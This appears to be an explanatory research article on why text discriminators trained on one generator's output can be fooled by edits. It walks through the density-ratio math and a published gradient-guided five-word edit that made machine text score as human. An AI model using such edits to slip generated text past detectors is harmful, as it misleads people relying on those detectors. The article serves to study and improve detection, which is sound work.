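# Why discriminators trained on one generator's output are fooled by edits, and how far distribution shift explains it

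## What a discriminator learns when one generator supplies the negatives

A discriminator is a model trained to score real examples higher than fake ones. The training examples labelled real, such as passages that people wrote, are called positives. Those labelled fake are called negatives, and they usually come from a generator, a second model that produces text or images. In a generative adversarial network, a design from 2014, the discriminator is there to improve the generator. Course notes from Princeton University compare the pair to a detective and a counterfeiter. People also use discriminators on their own to detect machine-written text or to pick the best of several candidate translations.

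A discriminator can be accurate on both human text and its generator's output and still fail on inputs close to them. Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019) found in *Real or Fake?* that changing a few words in a machine-written passage could flip the verdict to "human". They suggested that the edited passage is so improbable under the generator that training doesn't require the discriminator to be accurate on it. Whether that explanation works depends on what score training favors for text the generator is unlikely to produce, and the answer differs between text that people sometimes write and text that nobody writes.

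### Probability, perplexity and sampling

A typical language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, so it shrinks fast with length.

Perplexity puts the same information on a scale that does not depend on length. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so higher perplexity means less probable text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of an even choice among 20 tokens. A 40-token passage at that perplexity has a probability of 20⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁵².

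Now swap one token in that passage, replacing a token of probability 1/20 with one of probability 1/100,000, and suppose the other 39 keep their probabilities. The passage becomes 5,000 times less probable, while its perplexity only goes from 20 to about 25. This is a low-probability edit: a small change that makes a text much less probable under the generator. (In practice the odd token usually disturbs the probabilities of the tokens after it too, which makes the drop larger.)

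There is more than one way to sample negatives from a generator. Sampling at temperature 1 draws each token with the probability the model gives it, so unlikely tokens sometimes appear. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020) defines both, with k = 10 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Every token outside the top ten then has probability zero at that step, even if it would have been a reasonable choice.

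The discriminator outputs a score, which is higher for text it judges "more real". Some papers instead use energy, which is the score with its sign reversed, so training lowers the energy of real text and raises the energy of generated text.

### The loss and its optimum

The standard training loss is binary cross-entropy. Write s(x) for the score of an input x, and turn the score into a probability with the logistic function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives probability 0.5, and large positive scores give probabilities near 1. Read σ(s(x)) as the discriminator's estimate of the chance that x came from the positives. The loss is then

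L = − (average of log σ(s(x)) over the positives) − (average of log(1 − σ(s(x))) over the negatives).

Each term is the negative log of the probability the discriminator gives to the correct label. For a positive, the term is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Bakhtin and colleagues write the same expression without the minus signs and maximise it. Their generator continues an opening passage, so the probabilities are conditional on that passage, but the algebra is the same.

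What score minimises this loss? Call the probability of x in the real data p_data(x) and its probability under the generator p_gen(x). With unlimited samples, everything in the loss that involves one particular x is

p_data(x) · log(1 + e^(−s)) + p_gen(x) · log(1 + e^s).

The first part falls as the score rises and the second part grows. Suppose the discriminator is flexible enough to take any value at each x, whatever its values elsewhere. An exercise in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), on generative adversarial networks, asks the reader to make just this assumption. The expression can then be minimised one x at a time. Setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives

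p_gen(x) · σ(s) = p_data(x) · (1 − σ(s)),

and therefore σ(s) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)). Solving for the score itself:

**score(x) = log p_data(x) − log p_gen(x).**

The ideal score is the log density ratio, the logarithm of an input's probability under the real data divided by its probability under the generator. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since the loss trains the discriminator to estimate the probability that x is a positive, and x can only come from the real data or the generator. If the two sets differ in size, every ideal score shifts by the same constant, so the ranking doesn't change. With ten negatives per positive, each score drops by log 10, about 2.3.

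The second derivative of the expression is (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)) · σ(s) · (1 − σ(s)). It is positive wherever either probability is positive, so there is at most one minimum. It also measures how sharply the loss curves around that minimum, and it is proportional to how often x appears in training. The loss is therefore nearly flat for an input that almost never appears in either the real data or the generator's output.

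Rearranging the optimum gives log p_gen(x) + score(x) = log p_data(x). Bakhtin and colleagues build their text model on this identity, using the language model for a first estimate of how probable a passage is and the score to correct that estimate. They call the discriminator a model of the "residual", meaning what the language model gets wrong, so the score alone does not estimate how probable a passage is.

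### Three sentences

Suppose only three sentences exist, and people and the generator write them with the probabilities below. The last column shows the ideal discriminator's probability that a person wrote the sentence, if half the sentences it sees come from people and half from the generator.

| Sentence | Probability in real data | Probability under the generator | Ideal score | Ideal probability of "real" |
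|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.6999 | about 0.3 | +0.85 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.000000001 | +11.5 | 0.99999 |

The generator often produces sentence A, and people mostly write sentence B. People write sentence C once in ten thousand times, while the generator produces it once in a billion. C gets by far the highest score, and this is correct, because in an equal mix of human and generated text the odds are 100,000 to 1 that a person wrote it.

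So a very high score for an improbable sentence doesn't by itself show that training went wrong. The score ranks sentences by how strongly they indicate human rather than generated text, and a sentence can score high while being untypical of human writing, or bad. Adding the generator's log probability to the score ranks sentences by how common they are in human writing instead. For C the total is −20.7 + 11.5 = −9.2, the logarithm of 0.0001. This is the lowest total of the three, so C is the rarest of them in human writing.

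The ideal discriminator in this example labels A fake and B and C real, which is right for only 70 per cent of the positives and 70 per cent of the negatives. No other rule is more accurate, because the two sources overlap so much on A and B.

With finite data, the sign of C's score is well determined but its size is not. A million positives contain about 100 copies of C, while the chance that a million negatives contain even one is about one in a thousand. With no copies among the negatives, a discriminator free to set each score separately would push C's score up without limit, although the true ratio gives a score of 11.5. C also has little effect on the loss. Scoring it −11.5 instead of 11.5 would add only about 0.001 to a minimum loss of about 1.22. A discriminator of limited size could well score C wrongly to do slightly better on A and B, so training favors a high score for C but doesn't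 guarantee it.

The 100,000 to 1 odds hold only if the sentence is either human text or unedited generator output. If someone takes sentence A from the generator and changes a word so that it becomes C, the ideal score for C is still +11.5, because the loss compares only those two sources and doesn't account for edited machine text. An edit changes the ideal score by the change in log p_data minus the change in log p_gen, so it can raise the score while making the passage less likely under both distributions. For example, if an edit makes a passage a thousand times rarer among human texts and a million times rarer under the generator, the ideal score rises by log 1,000, or 6.9.

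### The support condition

The derivation assumed that both probabilities are above zero. Work on noise-contrastive estimation, the statistical method behind this kind of training, addresses the case where one of them is zero. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed learning a probability model of data by training a classifier to separate the data from artificial noise. The noise corresponds to the generator's samples here. If the noise distribution is known, the data distribution can be recovered from the ratio that the classifier learns.

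*Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012), the longer journal version, states that the noise must have non-zero probability wherever the data do. Here the generator supplies the noise, so its support (the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability) must contain the support of the real data. The paper's example of a failure is data that lie only on the positive half of the number line and noise that lies only on the negative half. The classifier separates the two perfectly but learns nothing about how the data are spread over the positive half.

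This follows from the algebra above. Where p_gen(x) is zero and p_data(x) is not, only the first part of the expression remains. It keeps falling as the score rises, so the ideal score is infinite for common and rare real inputs alike.

The condition keeps the estimate of the ratio reliable, but a discriminator can have excellent accuracy even when the condition fails, because sets of samples with no overlap are the easiest to tell apart. *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2024) calls the condition necessary "for discrimination", which is too strong if discrimination means telling two sets of samples apart.

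Top-k sampling gives zero probability to many passages that people write. Suppose, for illustration, that people choose a token outside the model's ten likeliest once in every twenty tokens. Then about 87 per cent of 40-token human passages would contain at least one such token. A top-10 generator could never produce those passages, so their ideal score is infinite. A machine-written passage also has an infinite ideal score after someone swaps in one token from outside the top ten, provided that people would write the result at least occasionally. Sampling at temperature 1 avoids the formal problem, because a standard language model gives every token some probability, however small.

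Bakhtin and colleagues rely on earlier results for the optimum, which they state for a generator with the same support as the data, unlimited data and a model with enough capacity. Real training sets are finite, so a text can be in the generator's support and still be missing from the negatives. If the generator produces a text with probability one in a billion, a training set of a million negatives will almost certainly not include it.

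### A sentence that neither pile contains

Suppose the example had a fourth sentence, D, which people write with probability 10⁻¹⁵ and the generator writes with probability 10⁻¹⁸. D is extremely rare in both human and generated text, but it still has an ideal score of log 1,000, or +6.9. If the two probabilities were swapped, the ideal score would be −6.9.

No training run of realistic size could distinguish these cases, because a million positives and a million negatives will contain no copy of D in either one. The loss is therefore the same whether the discriminator gives D a score of +20, 0 or −20, which is the flat curve from the second derivative. In *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the proof of the optimal discriminator ends by noting that the discriminator "does not need to be defined outside" the two supports. Strictly, that applies to inputs with probability zero under both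 distributions, but with a million examples a probability of 10 to the power −15 has the same effect. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) calls a discriminator trained on a finite dataset the "empirical discriminator", to distinguish it from the ideal one that the formula describes.

D still gets a score even though it did not appear in training, because a neural network returns a number for any input. That number depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights, and any features D shares with the training examples. It can be large enough to look like a confident prediction even though the training data did not determine it.

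C and D are easy to confuse because the generator assigns both an extremely low probability, but they differ in how often people write them. C gets a high score because it appears a hundred times among the positives, while no training example, positive or negative, bears on D. An edited passage with high perplexity under the generator could resemble either one, so telling which also requires a rough estimate of how often people write text of that kind.

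The three sentences are better understood as three types of sentence, each covering many strings that the discriminator treats as similar. If "of that kind" meant an exact string of tokens, nearly every passage of any length would be a D, because a 40-token passage with a probability of 10 to the power −52 should not be expected to appear in training even once. Discriminators still work on new passages because these share vocabulary, phrasing and structure with old ones. Which strings a discriminator treats as similar depends on the trained network and can't be determined from the loss, so there is room for dispute over whether a given edit made a passage unlike those seen in training.

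Accuracy on held-out samples doesn't show whether a discriminator has learned the correct density ratio either. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two bell curves of equal width, centred at m and −m. The true log density ratio is a straight line, 2m · x. Take m = 5 and a thousand samples from each curve. Almost certainly, every sample from the first curve is positive and every sample from the second is negative. A logistic regression has exactly the right form for this problem and separates the samples without error. But a steeper line always reduces its loss further, so the fitted slope grows without limit, although the correct slope is 10. The data contain no samples from the middle, where some from each curve would fall on the other's side, and only those samples could determine the slope.

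Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, use the term "density chasm" for the general problem that when two distributions are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate even if it estimates their density ratio poorly. More data improve the estimate only slowly. Gutmann and Hyvärinen had already advised choosing noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can solve too easy a task without learning much about the data's structure. A good language model is therefore a sensible source of negatives, but its resemblance to human writing on typical text doesn't help the classifier judge text that neither people nor the model produce.

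### Distribution shift, hard negatives and adversarial inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is used on. A discriminator's training inputs include both human and generated text, usually in equal parts. C is very improbable under the generator but still well within the training distribution, because the positives contain it. A test set full of D would be a shift. Distribution shift does not always cause errors. To address the density chasm, Rhodes and colleagues propose a chain of classifiers, each trained on its own stretch between the two distributions and then applied to the same inputs as all the others. They noticed this mismatch between training and use but did not find it a problem in practice. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023), however, calls the same mismatch distribution shift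 and argues that it can make the final estimate seriously inaccurate.

A hard negative is a negative that the current discriminator scores as nearly real. One way to find hard negatives is to draw several samples from the generator and train on the highest-scoring one, which the 2019 paper by Bakhtin and colleagues calls the "most offending" negative. This changes the training target because the negatives no longer follow p_gen. In the three-sentence example, suppose we draw two sentences from the generator each time and keep the higher-scored one. Sentence A is kept only when both draws are A, so its share of the negatives falls from 0.7 to 0.49, and B's share rises to about 0.51. The new ideal scores are about −0.49 for A and +0.32 for B, while C's barely changes, from 11.5 to 10.8. Picking the hardest of the generator's own samples therefore puts more weight on its convincing mistakes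 but has little effect on the scores of sentences it almost never writes. Editing negatives by hand or by program, however, can add C or D to the negatives directly.

An adversarial input is one altered by optimisation to make a model give the wrong answer. For a text discriminator, that can mean trying many word swaps and keeping the one that raises the score most. An input can be adversarial wherever it lies relative to the training data. An attacker who starts from a machine-written passage may end up at text like C, where a high score minimises the loss, or at text like D, where training did not determine the score. The search can also stop at a passage typical of the generator, which the discriminator scores too high because it learned such text badly.

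## The 2019 text discriminators and the five-word edit

Bakhtin and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, thought a discriminator could detect spam and machine-written stories, and could also improve a language model by scoring its output. The edit that fooled their discriminator is a worked example in an appendix. Most of the paper is about how accuracy changes with the generator, the subject matter and the position of the machine-written text, and several of those results are relevant to why the edit succeeded.

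### Real passages with machine-written ends

The positives came from three collections of English text: about half a billion words of fiction (Books), 16 billion words of news articles (CCNews) and 103 million words of Wikipedia (Wikitext). The researchers cut each collection into passages of 160 tokens. To make a negative, they kept 120 or 140 tokens of a real passage and had a language model write the other 40 or 20. One model wrote endings, and a second, trained to work from right to left, wrote beginnings. A negative shares at least three quarters of its tokens with a positive, and tokens 41 to 120 are always human-written.

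The simplest discriminator gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the tokens in a passage, ignoring their order. Two others are LSTMs, networks that read a passage one token at a time and keep a running summary. The strongest of this group is a transformer, a network that relates each token directly to the ones before it. It has 203 million parameters (adjustable numbers), as many as the main generator, and it was trained as a language model before it was trained to discriminate.

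The test negatives came from a generator with the same design and training text as the original one but different random starting weights. Bakhtin and colleagues give these accuracies in the journal version, in per cent, where guessing would give 50:

| Scorer | Books | CCNews | Wikitext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight per token | 59.8 | 58.6 | 56.3 |
| Larger LSTM | 86.7 | 80.1 | 72.8 |
| Transformer | 91.7 | 88.4 | 76.4 |
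| Improbability under the generator | 57.1 | 50.8 | 50.5 |

Giving each word a fixed weight does little better than guessing, so the better discriminators must use word order or context, not just a list of words the generator overuses. The method in the last row uses no trained discriminator and labels a passage human if its probability under the generator is low enough. This is close to useless here, probably in part because the probability covers all 160 tokens, most of which are human-written in both kinds of passage.

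An early version of the 2019 paper uses a harder measure, how often a real passage outscores all ten machine-written versions of itself. Guessing would give 9 per cent. The transformer reached 93.6 per cent on Books, 86.7 on CCNews and 75.0 on Wikitext.

Even on ordinary samples, most errors were machine-written passages taken for human, at least in one test where the split can be calculated. A larger discriminator had an overall accuracy of 89.9 per cent and took 17.8 per cent of machine-written passages for human. With equal numbers of each kind, it must have taken only about 2.4 per cent of human passages for machine-written.

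### Unfamiliar generators and unfamiliar subjects

Changing the generator's design reduced the discriminators' accuracy only to a limited extent. On Wikitext, a discriminator trained on a convolutional network's output was right 92.9 per cent of the time on that network's text and 81.2 per cent on a small transformer's. One trained on the small transformer's output scored 87.9 per cent on that transformer's text and 86.5 per cent on the convolutional network's. The two generators predict real text about equally well (perplexities of 35.4 and 33.5), so a difference in their strength explains little of why the second discriminator transferred better.

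On the ten-rival test with news articles, the transformer discriminator's score fell from 86.7 to 51.4 per cent when the test negatives came from a much stronger generator, with about seven times as many parameters. It did better than usual against weaker generators. On Wikitext, it scored 75.0 per cent against the generator design it had trained on and 86.8 per cent against a smaller one. The smaller generator's output also differed from the training distribution, but it was easier to detect.

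Similarly, a discriminator trained on 40-token endings dropped from 69.7 to 49.2 per cent on the ten-rival test when only 20 tokens were machine-written. A discriminator trained on 20-token endings reached only 53.8 per cent on the same test, so most of the drop comes from the task being harder. Less than five points come from the mismatch between training and test lengths, though Bakhtin and colleagues present the drop as a failure to generalise.

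Position mattered far more than length. The discriminator trained on 40-token endings scored 20.5 per cent when the machine text came at the beginning, while one trained on beginnings scored 83.1 per cent. The machine text was a typical sample from a comparable generator, with no odd words inserted. The discriminator largely missed it because its training data had never included machine text in that position.

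Changing the subject matter also lowered the transformer's accuracy, shown below in per cent. Each column uses different human text and a generator trained on different text.

| Trained on | Tested on Books | Tested on CCNews | Tested on Wikitext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 91.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| CCNews | 60.6 | 88.4 | 65.5 |
| Wikitext | 70.9 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| The two corpora not tested | 73.5 | 73.6 | 68.3 |
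| All three | 90.4 | 88.5 | 80.9 |

Training on all three corpora together restored the accuracy, and on Wikitext the pooled discriminator beat the one trained on Wikitext alone. Discriminators trained on two corpora and tested on the third beat the better of the two single-corpus discriminators by 2.6 points on Books and 2.8 on Wikitext, with no gain on CCNews. These figures, from the journal version's own table, don't support its claim that training on two corpora gives a large improvement on the third. The recovery came mainly from adding the test corpus to the training data, so it shows that one discriminator can cover several kinds of text but is much weaker evidence about kinds absent from its training.

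### Rarer words and harder negatives

The widest test used GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. Bakhtin and colleagues took a larger transformer discriminator, trained on all three corpora with negatives from their own generator, and applied it to GPT-2's output and to the kind of web text that GPT-2 imitates. For each size of GPT-2 there were samples made with top-k sampling and samples made at temperature 1, which lets the model use its less likely words. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

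| GPT-2 model | Top-k samples | Temperature 1 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 93.25 | 66.04 |
| Medium | 88.19 | 55.06 |
| Large | 83.88 | 64.03 |
| Largest | 79.18 | 61.29 |

Changing only the sampling method lowered the discriminator's accuracy by 27 points on the small model's output and to near chance on the medium model's. But samples with rarer words aren't inherently hard to detect. After further training on GPT-2 small's own output, the same kind of discriminator reached 99.80 per cent on the temperature 1 samples, slightly more than the 99.09 per cent it reached on the top-k ones. Even a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 88.29 per cent after training on such samples. The text contained enough evidence to detect them, but the original training hadn't taught the discriminator to use it.

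Harder negatives improved results on ordinary samples, but these results do not measure resistance to edits. The early version of the 2019 paper compared random negatives with the "most offending" ones. On the ten-rival test, averaging over three random negatives gave 68.0 per cent, training on the most offending of three gave 70.3, and training on the most offending of six gave 70.6. In the revised version, which reports accuracy, harder negatives raised it from 82.9 to 84.6 per cent.

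The early version does provide some indirect evidence on edits, though. It used the worst-negative setting for its experiments in general and already contains the five-word edit, so the discriminator that the edit fooled had apparently trained on hard negatives from its own generator. This fits the arithmetic in the three-sentence example, where picking the hardest samples hardly changed the score of a sentence that the generator almost never writes.

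### The edit, word by word

The example uses the first 120 tokens of a Wikipedia article on Robert Boulter, an English actor. They list his early roles and break off in the middle of a sentence about his co-stars. In the real article the next name is Derek Jacobi. The generator wrote "Chris Elliott" instead, then added some television specials and a drama degree. The discriminator gave the real continuation a score of −0.25 and the machine-written one −0.77, so it ranked the two correctly.

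To find words that would raise the second score, the researchers used the discriminator's gradient. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as each of those numbers changes. If g is the gradient at one position, then replacing the old token's vector by a new one gives an estimated score of

score(x) + g · (new vector − old vector).

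The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Trying every word in the vocabulary at each of the 40 machine-written positions would take about two million runs of the discriminator. With the gradient, a single pass through the network gives g for every position, and each candidate then takes one short calculation. The estimate is reliable for small changes in the vector, but swapping one word for another is a large change, so the actual score can differ.

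The search replaced five words. The paper also gives the score and the perplexity for each replacement made alone:

| Replacement | Score | Change in score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.77 | | 20.77 |
| Chris → Gor | −0.64 | +0.13 | 28.97 |
| Elliott → Trem | −0.56 | +0.21 | 38.86 |
| dealing → relates | −0.77 | 0.00 | 24.60 |
| graduating → Health | −0.35 | +0.42 | 39.52 |
| drama → edited | −0.49 | +0.28 | 27.45 |
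| All five | 0.00 | +0.77 | 117.30 |

(The paper prints the first single-word score as "−0.0.64", presumably a typo for −0.64.) The edited passage ends with "After Health with a degree in edited, Boulter worked as a". No human reader would think this was good prose, but it scores 0.00, higher than the real continuation's −0.25.

The logistic function converts the scores to a probability of "human" that rises from 0.32 before the edit to 0.50 after it, so the discriminator goes from weakly favoring "machine" to favoring neither label. This conversion is valid if the discriminator was trained with cross-entropy, the loss in the journal version. But the early version reports the same scores and describes a ranking loss, which only requires a real passage to outscore its machine-written counterparts by a margin. Adding a constant to every score leaves that loss unchanged, so under it a score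 of zero has no special meaning. The conversion would also give the unedited real passage a probability of only 0.44, which would classify it as "machine". It is safer to say that the edit raised the machine passage's score above the real one's.

Both versions give the explanation that the edited sentences have a very low probability under the generator, and that the discriminator fails "because it has never seen such negatives during training". The evidence for this is the rise in perplexity in one passage and a second edit that turned the real continuation into a "fake" one. Neither version reports a success rate over many passages or a comparison with edits that leave the text probable.

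### Testing the explanation on the published numbers

The five single replacements show that the score doesn't simply measure how improbable a passage is under the generator, because increases in perplexity only loosely matched increases in the score. "Relates" raised perplexity but left the score unchanged. "Trem" and "Health" raised perplexity to almost the same level, but "Health" raised the score twice as much. "Edited" had a smaller effect on perplexity than "Trem" and a larger one on the score. The search chose words for their estimated effect on the score, without regard to probability, so we can't infer much from these five about how perplexity and the score are related in general.

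The edit to the real passage is more of a problem for the distribution-shift explanation. Here the researchers searched for words that would lower the score. Five replacements, which turned "Derek Jacobi" into "connected Jacobi" and the "Menier Chocolate Factory" into the "Vaughanier cerning Factory", took the score from −0.25 to −0.78, almost exactly the score of the unedited machine passage. Perplexity rose from 77.68 to 142.85, so this edit also made the text much less probable under the generator. The discriminator's training data had no such negatives either, yet the score moved towards "machine".

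One of those five words had the effect expected from the ideal score, because a more predictable word made the passage look more like the generator's work. Replacing "Plymouth" with "London" lowered perplexity from 77.68 to 62.29 and lowered the score by 0.22, the largest fall. But "connected", "Vaughan" and "cerning" also lowered the score, even though they all raised perplexity.

The absence of similar negatives can explain why the score could be manipulated, but not why it went up. The edited Boulter passages resemble sentence D from the earlier example, since neither people nor the generator write "a degree in edited". Training doesn't determine the score of such text, so a search can push it in either direction.

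Bakhtin and colleagues measured the effect of random edits by replacing words or swapping neighbouring ones at each of the 160 positions and averaging the results over the whole Wikitext test set. Every kind of edit lowered the text's probability under the generator, at every position. The discriminator's score changed only for edits near the start or end of the passage, where it always rose. So the average edit near either end makes text look more human, although a deliberate search can find edits that do the opposite. The discriminator also scored blocks of random text above real text.

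Improbability alone doesn't easily explain the flat middle. An edit at position 80 makes the passage unlikely, and no training negative had a machine-made error there, yet the edit made no difference to the discriminator's output. This is because the middle was human-written in every training example, so the discriminator couldn't use it to tell positives from negatives. The ideal score is consistent with this explanation. It compares how likely people and the generator are to write the end of a passage given the rest, and an edit to the rest changes the text that both continue from. An edit's effect depends on whether it touches the places where the discriminator has learned to look for signs of the generator.

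### Top-k or temperature 1

The claim that the discriminator "has never seen such negatives" depends on how the researchers sampled the negatives. According to the 2019 paper, they used top-k sampling with k = 10, but according to the journal version, they sampled at temperature 1. The revised 2019 version and the journal version nevertheless report the same accuracies.

If the negatives were top-k samples, the claim is strictly true, because every machine-written token in them was among the ten likeliest at its position. One rare word at the end of a passage, such as "Health" after "After", would then be almost conclusive evidence of a human author. If the negatives were sampled at temperature 1, many of them contained an unlikely word or two, so a single rare word would be much weaker evidence. The edited passage would then be unfamiliar only because a finite sample is unlikely to include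 a passage with five odd words in 40 tokens.

A separate experiment helps to decide between them. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, trained discriminators on GPT-2 output from one sampling method and tested them on output from another. Their top-k setting was k = 40, and their "random" samples correspond to temperature 1. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

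| Trained on | Tested on top-k | Tested on random |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1 | 43.8 |
| Random | 47.8 | 81.7 |

The discriminator that scored 93.25 per cent on top-k samples from GPT-2 small and 66.04 per cent on temperature 1 samples appears to be the one in the top row. If it had been trained on temperature 1 negatives, it would probably have scored higher on the temperature 1 samples than on the top-k samples.

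In the early version of the 2019 paper, the real passage was less probable under the generator than all ten machine-written alternatives in 68.2 per cent of cases on Books, 62.2 per cent on CCNews and 53.3 per cent on Wikitext. If the generator imitated people perfectly and the researchers sampled at temperature 1, this would happen in about 9 per cent of cases. Some excess is expected because the generator was imperfect, but such a large excess also suggests that sampling had removed the unlikely words.

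The Boulter passage may have been sampled at temperature 1, because its perplexity before the edit was 20.77, which is high for text made only of top-ten choices. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, measured a perplexity of 4.98 for top-10 samples and 38.08 for temperature 1 samples. However, they used a much newer model, and one passage can be unusual. On balance, top-k seems the better guess for the printed accuracies. It would strengthen the authors' explanation for the edit to the machine passage, but not for the edit to the real one.

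Ippolito and colleagues found that their discriminators took most unfamiliar machine text for human. Half of each test set was machine-written, but the discriminator trained on top-k samples gave an average probability of "machine" of only 14.5 per cent on the set with random samples. The one trained on random samples gave only 7.3 per cent on the set with top-k samples. Top-k samples consist of the generator's most probable words, so machine text can fool a discriminator even when it is highly probable under the model that supplied the training negatives. It may be enough that the text lacks the particular signs the discriminator learned.

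Detectors are still sensitive to sampling. Dubois and colleagues tested 37 sampling settings and found some in which a detector's AUROC fell from above 0.99 to 0.01. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.01 means it got nearly every comparison backwards. The worst failures were among detectors that need no training examples and rely on machine text being less surprising than human text. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) reports a similar reversal at temperatures above 1.2, where probability can fluctuate more in machine text than in human text.

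### Adding the generator's probability back

Bakhtin and colleagues answered the objection that such a discriminator is easy to fool. They argued that its score only corrects the generator's estimate of a passage's probability, so an error in the score does no harm when that estimate is already tiny. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a working model based on this idea. The model adds the score to the generator's log-probability and rescales the result so that all probabilities sum to one.

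The published perplexities allow a check on the Boulter passages. If perplexity covers only the 40 tokens after the shared opening, as the journal version defines it for its language models, then the log-probability of the continuation in nats is −40 times the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

| Continuation | Perplexity | Log-probability | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, unedited | 20.77 | −121.3 | −0.77 | −122.1 |
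| Machine, edited | 117.30 | −190.6 | 0.00 | −190.6 |
| Real, unedited | 77.68 | −174.1 | −0.25 | −174.4 |
| Real, edited | 142.85 | −198.5 | −0.78 | −199.3 |

The edit to the machine passage lowers its log-probability under the generator by about 69 nats and raises its score by 0.77. The generator's estimate therefore falls by a factor of about 10³⁰, while the correction roughly doubles it, so the combined model gives the edited passage a far lower probability than the original.

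It is reasonable to assume that the perplexity covers only 40 tokens. If it covered all 160, the real continuation would have to be about 200 times less probable per token than the machine-written one, because the two share their opening. That is implausible for an ordinary list of theatre roles. Even if it were true, the edit would lower the log-probability by 277 nats, which would strengthen the reply. A ranking loss doesn't fix the units of the score, so 0.77 may not mean 0.77 nats, but the score would have to be understated by a factor of 90 to change the outcome.

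The discriminator's high score for the edited passage may instead be an accurate estimate of the density ratio, although the published data can't confirm this. If the score's rise of 0.77 matched the change in the ideal score, the edit would have lowered the passage's log-probability in human writing by about 68.5 nats, almost as much as under the generator. That's quite possible for a passage full of misplaced words.

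The reply works for text generation. Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 continuations from the language model and picked one with probability proportional to e raised to its score. Every candidate came from the generator under top-k sampling, so the discriminator would never have to score a passage like the edited one. On news text, adding a bidirectional discriminator lowered the estimated perplexity from 17.57 to about 14.6. Human raters preferred the combined model's continuations to the plain model's for 56 to 59 per cent of the test sentences, depending on the discriminator's size.

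This answer fails for detection. In the last column of the table, the sum is 52 nats higher for the unedited machine passage than for the real one. Adding the generator's probability penalises the strange edit, but it also rewards the generator's ordinary output, to which the generator assigns high probability. Judging whether a person wrote a passage requires the ratio, which the score estimates on its own. Detection was one of the two uses Bakhtin and colleagues set out with, and the edit remains a real weakness for that use.

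Selecting text by its score also makes it harder to detect. In Bakhtin and colleagues' combined model, one discriminator selects the generator's continuations that it scores as most human. A separately trained discriminator classified 31.8 per cent of the combined model's samples as human, compared with 17.8 per cent of the plain generator's, although nobody had edited the samples or added rare words.

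### Whether generated text is simpler to learn

The 2019 paper's second explanation is that the discriminator may have learned the regularities of generated text and not those of real text, because real text is much harder to model. If so, it would give a high score to anything its training generator didn't write. This was a surmise in 2019, but by 2020 both Deng and colleagues and the journal version state it more firmly. They note that positives and negatives play symmetric roles in the loss, so training can succeed by modelling either. They conclude that the discriminator will model the negatives, which are the generated texts, because these "have much simpler structure".

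The symmetry is a mathematical fact, but it leaves the choice open, so the conclusion rests on the claim about simplicity. None of the three papers measures how simple either kind of text is for a discriminator to learn, though some of their results fit the claim. Random text outscored real text, and random edits near the ends of a passage raised the score. Most of the machine samples that the discriminator classified most confidently contained repeated phrases, a common fault of language models. A discriminator that mainly detects such faults would score a passage as real once an edit had disrupted them.

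The edit to the real passage fits this explanation less well. Its five odd words made the text less typical of the generator, as measured by the generator itself, yet the discriminator judged it more machine-like than before. So the discriminator doesn't give a high score to everything the generator didn't write. The result is still consistent with a weaker explanation, that the discriminator responds to certain features common in its negatives, which a search can add to real text or remove from machine text.

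If that is right, the obvious remedy is to include edited text among the negatives. The 2019 paper recommends a wider variety of negatives, including sequences "generated adversarially by the same scoring function", but reports no discriminator trained that way. Deng and colleagues considered making negatives by slightly changing real passages, but decided against it because they wanted a model that could write text from scratch and thought such negatives would hardly help.

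## Explanations that compete with distribution shift, and how to tell them apart

Bakhtin and colleagues attributed the success of the five-word edit to gaps in the discriminator's training data. At least three other explanations fit the same scores, and they have different implications for how to fix the problem.

### Four explanations

If distribution shift is the explanation, the edited passage is like sentence D in the earlier example, and training doesn't determine its score. Errors are then likely, but the score could be too high or too low. Two discriminators trained from different random starting weights might disagree about the same passage, and adding similar passages to the training data should reduce the errors.

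With target mismatch, the score is correct for the question the discriminator was trained on (did a person or this generator write the passage?), but the user reads it as the answer to another question, such as whether the passage is genuine or good. Like sentence C, the edited passage is correctly given a high score because it is much rarer under the generator than in human writing. Every well-trained discriminator should make the same apparent mistake, and more data from the same two sources won't help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Many of these treat a classifier's uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but a classifier can also be uncertain about a familiar input that is ambiguous. Larger models and more data didn't solve the problem.

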